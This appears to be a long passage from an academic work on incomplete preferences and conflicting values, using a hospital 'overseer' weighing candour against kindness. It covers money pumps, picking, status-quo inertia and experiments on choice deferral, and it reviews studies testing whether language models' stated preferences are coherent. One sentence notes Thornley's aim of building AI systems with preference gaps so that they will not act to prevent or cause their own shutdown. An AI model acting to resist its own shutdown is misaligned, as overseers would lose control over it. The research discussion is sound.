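In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David must agree on a topping for a shared pizza, and each can veto a change. They both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy, while David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue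 that both would gain by signing a contract to give up these vetoes at least some of the time.

To see where the gain comes from, suppose two colleagues judge drafts of letters together. One gives candour a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.65, and each can veto an exchange. The colleague at 0.4 prefers draft B to both A and A-plus, while the colleague at 0.65 prefers both A and A-plus to B. Of their 100 letters, fifty start as A, with an offer to exchange A for B, and fifty start as B, with an offer to exchange B for A-plus.

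| | Letters sent as A | Letters sent as B | Letters sent as A-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both colleagues use their vetoes | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The contract leaves the number of Bs unchanged and replaces every A with an A-plus, so both colleagues gain. If 40 letters started as A and 80 as B, the colleague at 0.4 could agree to allow each exchange of B with probability one half. On average, 40 Bs would become A-plus and 40 As would become B, so the number of Bs would again stay the same.

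Under the contract, the colleagues act as if they ranked A-plus above B and B above A. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a contract is available whenever one option is better than another and a third is unranked against both. The small-improvement argument relies on this pattern, so the pattern covers most of the gaps that interest philosophers. Where it is absent, they show that a single utility function can describe the preferences. They present the argument as a core idea, not a rigorous proof, and list some weaknesses. For instance, the parties are far-sighted when they sign the contract but short-sighted when they trade, and they must agree about which offers are likely.

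Thornley answers that the colleagues lose because of the veto, not the gap. An overseer that applied the Caprice Rule to the whole batch would never refuse every exchange, since 50 As and 50 Bs are worse at every weight than 50 Bs and 50 A-pluses. It could make all the exchanges without signing anything. If the next batch offered A in exchange for B, and B-plus (5.5 and 8.5) in exchange for A, the overseer could make all of those too. It would then have exchanged A for B in one batch and B for A in the other, so no fixed ranking with a strict preference between A and B would describe what it did.

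If the overseer can't foresee the later offers, it will miss some gains. But it won't know that it missed them, so Thornley sees nothing in the experience that would push it to change its preferences. A designer who sets the preferences in advance is in a different position, and might want to close the gap. Suppose a short-sighted overseer will choose once between A and B. In one situation, choosing B would lead on to A-plus, so choosing A is a mistake. In another, choosing A would lead on to B-plus, so choosing B is a mistake. If the situations are equally likely and the overseer chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of a mistake is

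0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

whatever *p* is, and a fixed preference would not help. If the situation that leads to A-plus has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B cuts the chance of a mistake to 0.4. Offers are rarely so evenly balanced in practice, so a designer will often have some reason to close a short-sighted agent's gaps. Thornley notes that fewer mistakes need not mean better results overall, because some mistakes cost more than others.

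Wentworth replied that even far-sighted agents seldom know which offers they will get, and that this is easy to miss in small examples. Thornley proposes treating an uncertain future as a gamble. If exchanging A for B gives an even chance of later being offered A-plus, the overseer compares A with that gamble, and may keep A if it has no preference between them. A critic objected that keeping A must be a mistake, since the exchange leads either to A-plus, which is better than A, or to B, which is not worse.

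The objection relies on a principle that turns out to be dangerous. It counts one gamble as better than another if it sometimes gives a better result and never a worse one, even when some of the results are unranked. Consider four gambles on the toss of a coin, where B-minus scores 4.5 for candour and 7.5 for kindness:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | B | B |
| A-plus or B-minus | A-plus | B-minus |
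| Always A | A | A |
| A-minus or B-plus | A-minus | B-plus |

This principle is meant to save the overseer from a loss, but it would give the overseer a preference cycle in which each gamble is better than the one below it and the last is better than the first. For example, "always B" is better than "A-plus or B-minus" because B is better than B-minus on tails, while B and A-plus are unranked on heads. The overseer's scores don't support the principle either. At a weight of 0.7, "always A" is worth 7.2 points, while "A-plus or B-minus" is worth only 6.55 on average.

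### How far past choices narrow later ones

Remembering the drafts it has turned down might gradually close the gaps in the overseer's preferences, even if it never signs a contract, because each rejected draft can rule out others later. Thornley accepts that an agent following his rule will choose as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down a wide enough range of options. He thinks this might take a very long time, or never happen.

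Petersen distinguishes between what an agent may choose, what it must choose and what it does choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict that it will eat, but the mule still doesn't prefer hay and might go to the water if it faced the same choice again. Wentworth was not convinced, because in many applications only behaviour matters, and an agent that settles on a plan at the start will act from then on as if it had a complete ranking. Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI systems that won't spend resources on preventing or causing their own shutdown, so it matters a great deal to him whether the gaps still show in an agent's behaviour.

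Wentworth and Petersen seem to be talking about different stretches of time. Wentworth is right that the agent behaves as if it had made up its mind within one plan, but Petersen is right that it need not choose the same way in a separate decision later.

Petersen finds that his rule does somewhat narrow the agent's choices when options appear that the agent had never considered. If the overseer chose B over A and A-minus then unexpectedly becomes available, the rule excludes A-minus, even though the overseer still has no preference between A-minus and B. He proves that this effect is limited when options fall into separate groups and the agent can rank all the options within a group but none across groups. In that case, the rule never excludes the best option in any group.

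The overseer's drafts don't fall into such groups. A version of draft A that scores 9 for candour and 6.5 for kindness is better than both A and B at every weight, so both are comparable with it, though not with each other. Petersen's theorem therefore doesn't apply to an overseer that weighs candour against kindness, and the overseer's past choices could narrow its later ones by more than the theorem's limit.

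### Same values, different verdicts

Suppose several overseers have the same range of weights and the same information. Each must now choose between B and A-minus, but they passed up different drafts earlier.

| Draft the overseer passed up earlier | May it choose B? | May it choose A-minus? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No |
| B-plus | No | Yes |
| Neither | Yes | Yes |

The overseer that passed up A must choose B, and the one that passed up B-plus must choose A-minus. They disagree about which draft to send even though they value candour equally. A consistency check that compared only their verdicts would report a conflict, and someone might wrongly conclude that one had misjudged the drafts.

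If an overseer had passed up both A and B-plus, the rule would exclude both remaining drafts. An agent that looks ahead will avoid this position if it can, but one that didn't foresee its options needs a fallback, such as setting the rule aside when it excludes every option.

Patients may also object that two people with the same illness and the same question could receive quite different letters because of drafts neither of them saw. The overseer can limit this by deciding which past options count. The rule is meant to keep it from ending up with less than it could have kept, so a draft it rejected for last week's patient need not bind it this week, unless it is planning the two letters together. This limit makes the rule interfere much less with later decisions, and the gaps last longer. But the overseer then has to judge which decisions belong together, much as Jenny had to before she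 could bargain between her theories.

### What a group has to write down

Unlike a single overseer, a group can't rely on its own memory. Suppose a team of reviewers shares the range from 0.3 to 0.7. On Monday, one reviewer exchanges draft A for draft B. On Thursday, another reviewer compares B with A-minus, has no preference, and picks A-minus. Neither reviewer has chosen a draft worse than one they personally passed up, but the team has traded A for a worse version of it.

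To prevent this, the record has to include the rejected drafts in enough detail to compare them with new ones, and reviewers have to consult it before they choose. A log of verdicts would not be enough, because Thursday's reviewer could read that B won on Monday without learning which drafts it beat.

A team without such records can follow a rule Wentworth once suggested and exchange a draft only for one it prefers. Monday's reviewer would then keep A. No series of exchanges can leave the team with a worse draft than it started with, because every exchange is an improvement at every weight. However, the team will also keep A when exchanging it for B would have led to A-plus.

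The team can also pick one weight from its range and use it until the series of exchanges ends. With a weight of 0.6, for example, it prefers A to B, but it would still accept B if it foresaw that this would lead to A-plus. The reviewers need to share only the weight and the list of coming offers. But they have to accept a complete ranking during the series, which is a small and temporary version of what Wentworth and Lorell predict.

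### What would decide the dispute

Thornley and Gustafsson disagree partly about whether a lost option can give an agent a reason now. Gustafsson would have the stronger case if he could show that separability holds even when the past is used only to break ties. A defender of resolute choice would need to explain why an agent should still follow a plan once it can no longer get what the plan was meant to protect.

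Wentworth and Lorell's prediction is easier to test. Thornley describes a way to detect a gap from behaviour. If an agent willingly trades A for B but then won't trade B for A-plus, an improved version of A, it isn't indifferent between A and B, because an indifferent agent would take the improvement. Researchers could run this test on artificial agents before and after a long period of trading, using new choices unconnected with the earlier ones. They would need to vary how far ahead the agents can plan and how lopsided the offers are. If the gaps closed even in agents that plan well, Wentworth and Lorell would be right. If they closed only in short-sighted agents facing lopsided offers, that would support Thornley's diagnosis that the problem is how those agents choose.

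## Whether unresolved conflict leads to paralysis

An overseer that nobody can exploit still doesn't help the patient if it never sends a letter. People who warn that value conflict causes paralysis may mean that the agent can't act at all, that it can act but keeps to the status quo too often, or that it acts without an adequate reason. An agent can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, a hospital committee that tossed a coin over every hard case would always act, but it might struggle to explain its decisions to patients.

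### Buridan's ass and picking

In the usual story, Buridan's ass starves between two identical, equally close haystacks because it has no reason to go to one rather than the other. Shoppers face the same situation with two identical, equally close cans of soup, yet they take one. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" in their 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing". They distinguished it from choosing, in which a person's act is "determined by the differences in one's preferences", as quoted in the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*. A person can still pick when their preferences don't favour any of the options.

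In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a hunch, acting on a brute desire and tossing a coin. A shopper who picks just takes a can, without suspecting that it is better, as someone with a hunch does, or leaving the choice to a coin toss.

The ass confuses having no reason to prefer one haystack with having no reason to eat. The overseer would make the same mistake if it sent nothing because it couldn't rank drafts A and B. Sending nothing scores 0 for both candour and kindness, so either draft is better however the two values are weighted. Even in Beirlaen's example, where someone is commanded both to close a door and not to close it, the person can still act, since they will do one or the other whatever they think.

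Picking between drafts A and B is harder than picking between cans, because each draft has something the other lacks. Caspar Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, says that lacking a preference in such a case can be turbulent, a "tortured ambivalence". But a painful pick is still possible, and an agent that can make one is not literally paralysed.

### Leaving the status quo only for something better

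Agents that can act may still be too reluctant to change anything. The economist Truman Bewley built a theory around this reluctance in *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002), first circulated in 1986. His agents are unsure about probabilities rather than values, but like the overseer, they have a range instead of a single number.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, and you will say only that the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. You prefer the ticket to a sum of money if the ticket is worth more at every probability in that range. You would buy it for less than 30 cents, or sell it for more than 70 cents if you already had it. At 50 cents, you have no preference. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer, so at 50 cents you would neither buy the ticket nor sell it. He thought this might explain why people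 who disagree about a decision so seldom bet against each other.

For the overseer, inertia means replacing a draft only when the new one is better at every weight. Wentworth once suggested this rule, and it protects a single overseer from exploitation just as it protects a team without records.

Even with inertia, the overseer will choose a draft over silence, since both drafts are better than silence at every weight. But once it has settled on a draft, it is hard to move. Bewley notes that two people with the same preferences may start at the same point, move to different options and then each stay there. An overseer that has settled on A, which scores 9 for candour and 3 for kindness, would replace it with a draft scoring 7 for candour only if the new draft scored more than 7.67 for kindness. It would never accept a draft scoring 5 for candour, even one with full marks for kindness.

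Bewley writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality", only consistent with it. He says in its favour that it simplifies life, because people change their plans less often. But one of his examples shows that it can leave someone who doesn't look ahead worse off. A woman borrows against next year's income, which may be high or low, and ignores a small chance that someone will offer her insurance against a low income. If the offer comes, buying insurance is better at some probabilities in the range she considers and worse at others, so inertia makes her refuse it. If she had borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy a little insurance if offered it, she would have been better off on average at every probability in that range.

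### A veto for every value

Under inertia, a new option replaces the current one only if it ranks higher at every weight in the overseer's range. This test would be stricter if the weight on candour could run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0.3 to 0.7. A draft that scores 7 for candour and 8 for kindness can replace A, though at a candour weight of 0.7 it scores only 7.3 to A's 7.2. A rule that blocked any loss of candour would reject this draft, because it is less candid than A.

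Such vetoes add up quickly. Suppose each of *n* values favours a proposed change half the time, independently of the others. The probability that they all favour it is (1/2)ⁿ, as is the probability that they all oppose it.

| Number of values | All favour the change | All oppose it | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

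With five values, the status quo survives about 97% of proposals. In most of those cases the values conflict, and whichever option was already in place would have survived.

Real proposals usually do better than this, because people design them to satisfy several values at once. If each proposal had an independent 80% chance of satisfying each of the five values, about a third would satisfy all five. Vetoes also slow change more than they stop it. Even at the original odds, a committee that considered 20 independent proposals would have a 47% chance of approving at least one.

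But some values favour inaction nearly every time. Suppose the overseer also wants to avoid any statement that might turn out to be false. Silence always meets that standard, so if the value has a veto, the patient may never get a letter. A single extreme theory can have much the same effect, as with the infectious incomparability described earlier.

### Whether conflict makes people put decisions off

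In Bewley's model, agents keep to the status quo by assumption. *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) retells a real example from the economist Thomas Schelling. He went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia for his children, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop.

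Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this idea in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). They asked students to imagine wanting a CD player and passing a shop with a one-day sale. One group of 121 students could buy a popular Sony or wait to learn more about the various models. Another group of 124 could also buy a top-of-the-line Aiwa. For a third group of 62, the Aiwa was an inferior model at its full price.

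| Players on offer | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony at $99 | 66% | – | 34% |
| Sony at $99, better Aiwa at $169 | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Sony at $99, inferior Aiwa at $105 | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Someone who would rather buy the Sony than wait shouldn't start to prefer waiting because a second good player is available. In another experiment, Tversky and Shafir ruled out the innocent explanation that the second bargain made students expect more bargains elsewhere. They showed people all 12 available options beforehand, which were either gambles or student flats. Some people could then choose between a 65% chance of $15 and a 30% chance of $35, or pay $1 to add a random gamble from the list. For others, the second gamble was a 65% chance of $14, which is plainly worse than the first. Averaged over the gambles and a similar problem about flats, people asked for another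 option 64% of the time when the choice was hard and 40% when it was easy.

They also ran an experiment with real goods. Eighty students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could exchange the money for a prize. When the prize was a metal pen, 75% took it. When they could choose between the metal pen and a pair of plastic ones, only 47% took either.

These results now look much less secure. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications, some direct and some with altered designs, with 26,703 participants in total. They concluded that their data cast doubt on whether the effect replicates, and that finding a robust link between conflict and deferral would take more research. Simonson also co-wrote the 1993 article that presented the original results as evidence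 for a general theory of choice.

People may also put off hard choices because the choices are important. The seven experiments in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) found that people deferred important decisions more often than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect didn't depend on conflict between the options, though it disappeared when one option was clearly best. A reviewer who keeps putting off letters to dying patients may therefore be delaying because the letters matter rather than because candour conflicts with kindness.

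There is therefore no firm evidence that conflict by itself makes people stick with the status quo. The danger from vetoes is easier to establish because it follows from the veto rule itself, regardless of the psychology of the people using it.

### A sweetened box

An overseer that acts promptly may still have no reason to send A rather than B. For this reason, Jitendranath denied that Sen's rule justifies such a choice. Hare's puzzle shows that an agent sometimes has a reason to take one option even when it can't rank any of the possible results.

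Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, illustrates the puzzle with vouchers for two holidays, one skiing and one on a beach. You have no preference between them, and an extra $20 with either wouldn't change that. Someone tossed a fair coin to decide which voucher to put in a larger box and which in a regular one, then added $20 to the larger box. You can't see inside either box.

| | Heads | Tails |
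|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Skiing + $20 | Beach + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach | Skiing |

If you consider your prospects, you should take the larger box, because both boxes give you an even chance of each holiday and only the larger one has the money. But if you compare the prizes, you already know that you don't prefer what is in the larger box. On heads, the comparison is between skiing plus $20 and the beach, and on tails, it is between the beach plus $20 and skiing, and you have no preference in either case.

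Doody shows that any theory that allows such gaps must reject at least one of four principles:

- **Neutrality.** If two options give the same results with the same probabilities, you should be indifferent between them.
- **Strict dominance.** If one option gives a result you prefer however the coin lands, you should prefer that option.
- **Sensitivity to sweetening.** Whatever you prefer to one option, you should also prefer to any other option that you consider exactly as good.
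- **Never worse.** If you wouldn't prefer the result of X to the result of Y however the coin lands, you needn't prefer X to Y.

The conflict shows up when we consider the larger box without the $20. Neutrality implies that you should be indifferent between that box and the regular one. Dominance implies that you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the larger box without it. Sensitivity to sweetening then implies that you should prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box, but "never worse" implies that you don't have to.

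Hare cautiously favours taking the money, because any reason for choosing the regular box applies equally to the larger one, which also contains $20. Miriam Schoenfield objects that this requires people to care about something other than actually getting what they value. An overseer that scores options on every weight in its range must choose the larger box, as Hare does, because it has a higher average score on every ranking of the holidays. Doody places Levi and Sen in the same camp.

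### Paying for the box or rolling a die

Because neutrality and "never worse" are both controversial, Doody also derives a contradiction without assuming either. In this version, you can pay $2.50 to get the larger box for certain, which leaves you with a holiday and $17.50. Or you can roll a die and get the regular box on a 1 and the larger box for free on any other roll.

The die gives you a better result five times out of six. On a 1, it gives you a holiday that you can't rank against the one you would have paid for. Doody proposes that you needn't prefer one option to another if the other is never worse and is more than 50% likely to be better. On this principle, you needn't prefer paying. But these comparisons imply that you should:

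1. Paying for the larger box is better than having the regular box plus $17, since you get the same chances of each holiday and 50 cents more.
2. The regular box plus $17 is better than the regular box plus a five-in-six chance of $20.25, which is worth about $16.88 on average.
3. The regular box with that chance of $20.25 is better than letting the die decide, which offers the same chances of each holiday and a five-in-six chance of only $20.
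4. So, by transitivity, paying is better than letting the die decide.

Doody supports steps 1 and 3 by moving one holiday at a time, although these steps seem to assume neutrality. The regular box gives you the beach on heads and skiing on tails. If the skiing holiday moves from tails to heads, you gain a skiing holiday on heads and lose one on tails, so the change is neither good nor bad. Moving the beach holiday from heads to tails balances in the same way. You now have the holidays from the larger box, without having compared skiing with the beach. The argument assumes that each holiday is worth as much to you whether or not you also have the other, and that you are neutral about risk.

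Someone who evaluates options only by their prospects will pay, and must explain why Doody's principle seemed right. Someone who keeps the principle will probably have to give up transitivity, which can expose them to money pumps. One could also conclude that people should resolve their ambivalence before they turn to decision theory. Doody thinks that would be giving up too early, because everyone is ambivalent about some things and may be right to be.

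The overseer's method explains fairly well what is wrong with Doody's principle. The principle counts how often the die does better but doesn't count by how much. Averaged over the coin toss, a roll of 1 costs you $17.50, while any other roll saves you only $2.50. My Favourite Option left out the stakes in a similar way when it implied that Susan should not split the drug.

### Ways out of a deadlock

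None of this helps an overseer that must send either A or B, with no coin toss and no money involved. It can explain why it ruled out silence and draft C, but it still needs a way to choose between A and B.

Picking arbitrarily is the quickest way to settle a tie, but people who think they are doing so may be favouring one option systematically. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Slovic had people adjust two packages of cash and coupons until they found them equally valuable. A week later, 88% of them chose the package that offered more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. An overseer with the same habit would choose candour over kindness in every close case if it considered candour even slightly more important.

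The wording of a question can also affect which option people choose. In another experiment, people read about two parents in a custody case. One was average in every respect. The other was very close to the child and earned more, but travelled a lot and had minor health problems. The second parent was named by 64% of people when the question was who should get custody, and by 55% when it was who should be denied it.

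Separate picks may also fail to fit together. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a puzzle by Brian Hedden in which you add $50 to either a safari or a scuba holiday on Monday, then choose one of the holidays on Tuesday. If you pick at random on both days, you have a 50% chance of choosing the holiday without the money. You can avoid this by committing on Monday to one of your possible rankings and using it again on Tuesday, but then Monday's pick determines Tuesday's choice.

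Drawing lots removes the influence of wording and habit, and gives similar patients the same chance of each letter. The overseer still has to set the odds, and even odds are no more neutral than a weight of 0.5. It must also be willing to tell a patient that it rolled a die to decide how much he would learn about his illness. If it draws again at each step in a series of choices, it can still end up with A-minus.

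A second-tier rule, such as Levi's security test, avoids leaving the choice to chance by adding a further standard. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes a vote among the complete rankings that fit the agent's preferences. If we know only that A-plus is better than A, B can come first, second or last, so A-plus comes top in two of the three possible rankings and wins. This prevents the trades from A-plus to B to A, but the result depends on which other options are listed. With ten versions of A, each worse than the one before, B has eleven possible places. The best version of A comes top in ten of those eleven rankings, so a reviewer who wanted A to win could add worse versions of it.

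A reversible default lets the overseer act now and reconsider later. B, which leaves out the figures, suits this better than A, because the overseer can add figures in a later letter but can't make the patient forget them. Meanwhile, the patient loses some time for planning. The default may also become permanent. If the overseer follows Bewley's rule when it reconsiders, it will keep B, since A isn't better at every weight. To avoid this, it has to compare the drafts as if it had not yet sent either.

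A deadline limits how long the overseer can deliberate, but it needs a fallback to work. The CD players in Tversky and Shafir's question were on sale for one day, and 46% of the students still chose to wait when both good models were available. If the hospital rules that B goes out on Friday unless the reviewers agree on something else, the patient will get a letter. But any reviewer who prefers B can win by stalling.

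A deadline may also cut off a useful inquiry, although people sometimes wait for information that wouldn't change their decision. In another of Tversky and Shafir's experiments, students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told they had passed, 54% bought it, as did 57% of those told they had failed. Of those told the result would come in two days, only 32% bought it, and 61% preferred to pay $5 to keep the offer open until they knew. Before delaying a letter to find out more, the overseer should ask whether any answer would change which draft it sends.

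## Telling lasting conflict from noise in people's and models' answers

An overseer whose values really do conflict can pick an option, draw lots or set a deadline. But someone who sees only its verdicts can't be sure that its values conflict. The overseer may have made a mistake, favoured whichever draft it read first, or lacked a fact about the patient. Or the form may have offered only "A is better" and "B is better", so it had to tick one. Each of these explanations can be tested. It makes sense to start with the simplest, a mistake or the effect of reading order, because the later tests are hard to interpret until these are ruled out.

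### Repeating the question and reversing the order

Repeating questions that have clear answers gives an estimate of how often the overseer slips. For example, a draft with 4 for candour and 7 for kindness is worse than B at every weight in the overseer's range. Suppose the overseer wrongly picks that draft over B once in 20 comparisons, but splits 11 to 9 between A and B. If the overseer slipped equally rarely on both pairs, the chance of such an even split would be less than one in a million. But people may slip more often when two drafts are close, so an even split suggests that the overseer has no firm preference but doesn't show why.

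Giving the same answer every time doesn't prove that there is a preference. An overseer that always picks the first draft will look consistent until someone swaps the drafts. If it sees each order ten times, it will choose each draft ten times in total, which looks like random choice, so researchers need to record the results for each order separately. Researchers often run language models at "temperature 0", a setting at which a model gives its most likely answer each time. Repeating a question word for word then reveals little, so they have to vary the order or the wording instead.

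### Allowing "neither"

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested how giving language models more answer options affects the results. They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority, and ranked 16 values from the answers. They then built another ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served some of the values. In one version the models had to choose a side, and in the other they could also answer "equal" or "depends".

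When the models could give these neutral answers about the values themselves, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Mahajan and colleagues then measured how well each model's two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about values raised the agreement markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models.

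The rise suggests that the forced format had mixed firm priorities with answers that a model gave only because it had to answer. The fall is harder to interpret because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. When a model was neutral about most dilemmas, its ranking was based on only the few that remained, so low agreement between such rankings doesn't show that the model acts against its values.

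Neutral answers don't establish a value conflict either. "Equal" expresses indifference, which is different from a preference gap. A model may answer "depends" because the question leaves out facts it needs, or because its values would conflict whatever the facts were. If Ross is right that no general ranking of duties is believable, "depends" is also the correct answer when the question is whether privacy or truthfulness matters more in the abstract.

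A better form would have separate boxes for "equally good", "neither is better, and they aren't equal" and "I need to know more". Anyone who ticks the last box should say what they need to know, and then answer again for each possibility. Suppose the overseer says its choice depends on whether the patient's daughter will be with him when he reads the letter. If it prefers A when she will be there and B when she won't, a phone call can settle the choice. If it still has no preference in either case, the missing fact doesn't explain why it couldn't choose.

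### Noticing that a question is open

Extra answer options help only if the person or model answering notices when to use them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models other people's rankings and asked questions that the rankings sometimes left open. For example, if all you know is the order in which someone ranks four dishes, you can't tell whether they would rather have the first and fourth or the second and third.

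Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on three types of ranking. When the correct answer was that the comparison between two bundles was undecided, no model gave it more than 20% of the time on any type. The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. But when one bundle was clearly better, accuracy was 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and ranking type.

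Setting the temperature to 0 made no difference for the two models on which Hosseini and colleagues could do so. The error was therefore systematic, and someone who only repeated the question would have found a stable preference that was not in the original ranking. Forced answers can also make a tie look like a preference. When an item was tied for the last place in someone's top group, GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time if that option was available. When only yes or no was allowed, it placed the item in the top group 90% of the time.

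Giving models the option to abstain doesn't reliably fix the problem. In another task, the models had to work out from a list of 150 comparisons whether one item ranked above another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognized the pairs that the list left undecided when it answered freely, but always did when "not enough information to decide" was an option. With that option available, though, its accuracy on a set of pairs that the list did settle fell from 100% to 33%, because it abstained when it should have answered.

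The models made the opposite mistake when they had to choose, from a short list, a way of pairing people or swapping their possessions that met a strict test of stability.

| Model | Chose "none of the above" when an option was valid | Chose it when no option was valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 3% |

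These tasks test how well models reason about preferences in the prompt, not what the models value. Newer models may do better. But the results matter to an overseer that wants help applying its preferences. If the overseer gave such a model its range of weights and asked it to rank A and B, the model might confidently give a ranking that the range doesn't support.

### Adding a small improvement

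Suppose the overseer still splits evenly between A and B after all this, and says that it has every fact it needs. The drafts may be almost equally good, so that small slips decide each comparison, or the overseer may have a preference gap. The small-improvement argument suggests a way to tell. The overseer compares A-plus, the slightly better version of A, with both A and B. Twenty comparisons of each pair might come out like this:

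| Comparison | If A and B are almost equal | If there is a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–10 | 10–10 |
| A-plus against A | 19–1 | 19–1 |
| A-plus against B | about 19–1 | about 10–10 |

If A and B are at the same point on a single scale, an option that beats A 19 times out of 20 should beat B about as often.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a larger test of this kind on language models. They took statements about the state of the world and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They kept 100 ladders after a quality check. They then paired every step with each of 30 fixed statements and asked the model 20 times per pair which state of the world it preferred, reversing the order half the time. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose each step at least as often as the one below it.

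On average across 16 set-ups, only 59.5% of the ladder comparisons passed. Pass rates ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had completed only the first stage of training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. But when two steps of the same ladder were compared directly, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. A model could therefore choose the improved version of a statement over the weaker one, yet be less likely to choose the improved version than the weaker one over a third statement.

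That doesn't fit a preference gap, in which a small improvement makes no difference rather than doing harm. But the test is too strict to measure incoherence on its own, because a model fails if the improved version gets even one fewer choice out of 20 at a single step. By my calculation, an overseer with a real gap between a fixed draft and all seven versions of another, who tossed a fair coin every time, would pass less than once in 500 attempts despite having nothing wrong with its preferences, whereas one that always chose the fixed draft would pass. Ajayi and colleagues report that the models usually chose decisively rather than splitting evenly, so coin-tossing probably doesn't explain most of the failures. They also accept that the models may not have been able to tell some neighbouring versions apart.

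Switching on reasoning raised the smallest GPT-5.4 model's score from 25.3% to 58.2%, which suggests that some of its reversals came from answering too quickly. Reasoning also raised the larger GPT-5.4 models' scores, but it lowered the score of GLM-4.5's hybrid version from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real moral disagreement in their training text, but the evidence is thin, with one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom. The models also had no "neither" option, so the test can't distinguish a gap from a forced guess.

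### Whether one ranking fits people's choices

One way to look for lasting conflict is to check whether a single ranking could have produced all of an agent's answers. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) did this in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, which asked 1,745 participants how a country should end a war it was certain to win. Bombing would kill civilians but end the war sooner, saving a larger number of soldiers. Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers, and 15 of them allowed a compromise between killing no civilians and killing as many as it took to end the war at once.

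The test comes from the economics of consumer choice. A shopper who buys one basket when another was affordable reveals that the first is at least as good to her, and later purchases should not contradict this. The standard is called the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Two of the war scenarios show how someone could violate it, with lives in millions:

| Scenario | Spare all civilians | Compromise | Save all soldiers |
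|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 2 soldiers | 0 civilians, 4 soldiers |
| 2 | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |

Suppose someone chooses the compromise in scenario 1 and sparing all the civilians in scenario 2. The first choice implies that saving one million civilians and two million soldiers is at least as right as saving two million civilians. The second implies that saving two million civilians is at least as right as a compromise that saves a million more soldiers than the one in scenario 1. No single ranking that values every life is consistent with both choices.

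Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the condition, had no such contradictions, whereas simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations. Participants who always chose the same extreme could not violate the axiom, so the 71% who compromised at least once provide a better test of consistency. Of these, 58% to 64% had no violations in a given condition.

Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random mistake. In the main condition, only 39% of them had no consistency violations, and 24% had more than seven. Because a single mistake can cause many violations, counting them can greatly overstate how many of a person's judgments need revising.

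Some changes of answer were reasonable. In the main condition, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Each participant also judged the same 21 sets of numbers in another condition, where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. On a scale where 0.5 means equal weight, the average weight on civilians' lives was 0.61 in the main condition, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers. Comparing only the numbers of deaths would make these answers look inconsistent, but consent is a good reason to answer differently.

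The results are evidence against the idea that people can't weigh a ban on harming bystanders against lives saved. The psychologist Joshua Greene, who had suggested this, replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that the theory still can't explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice. Whoever is right about the psychology, people's answers show that two values can conflict and still produce a stable pattern of choice.

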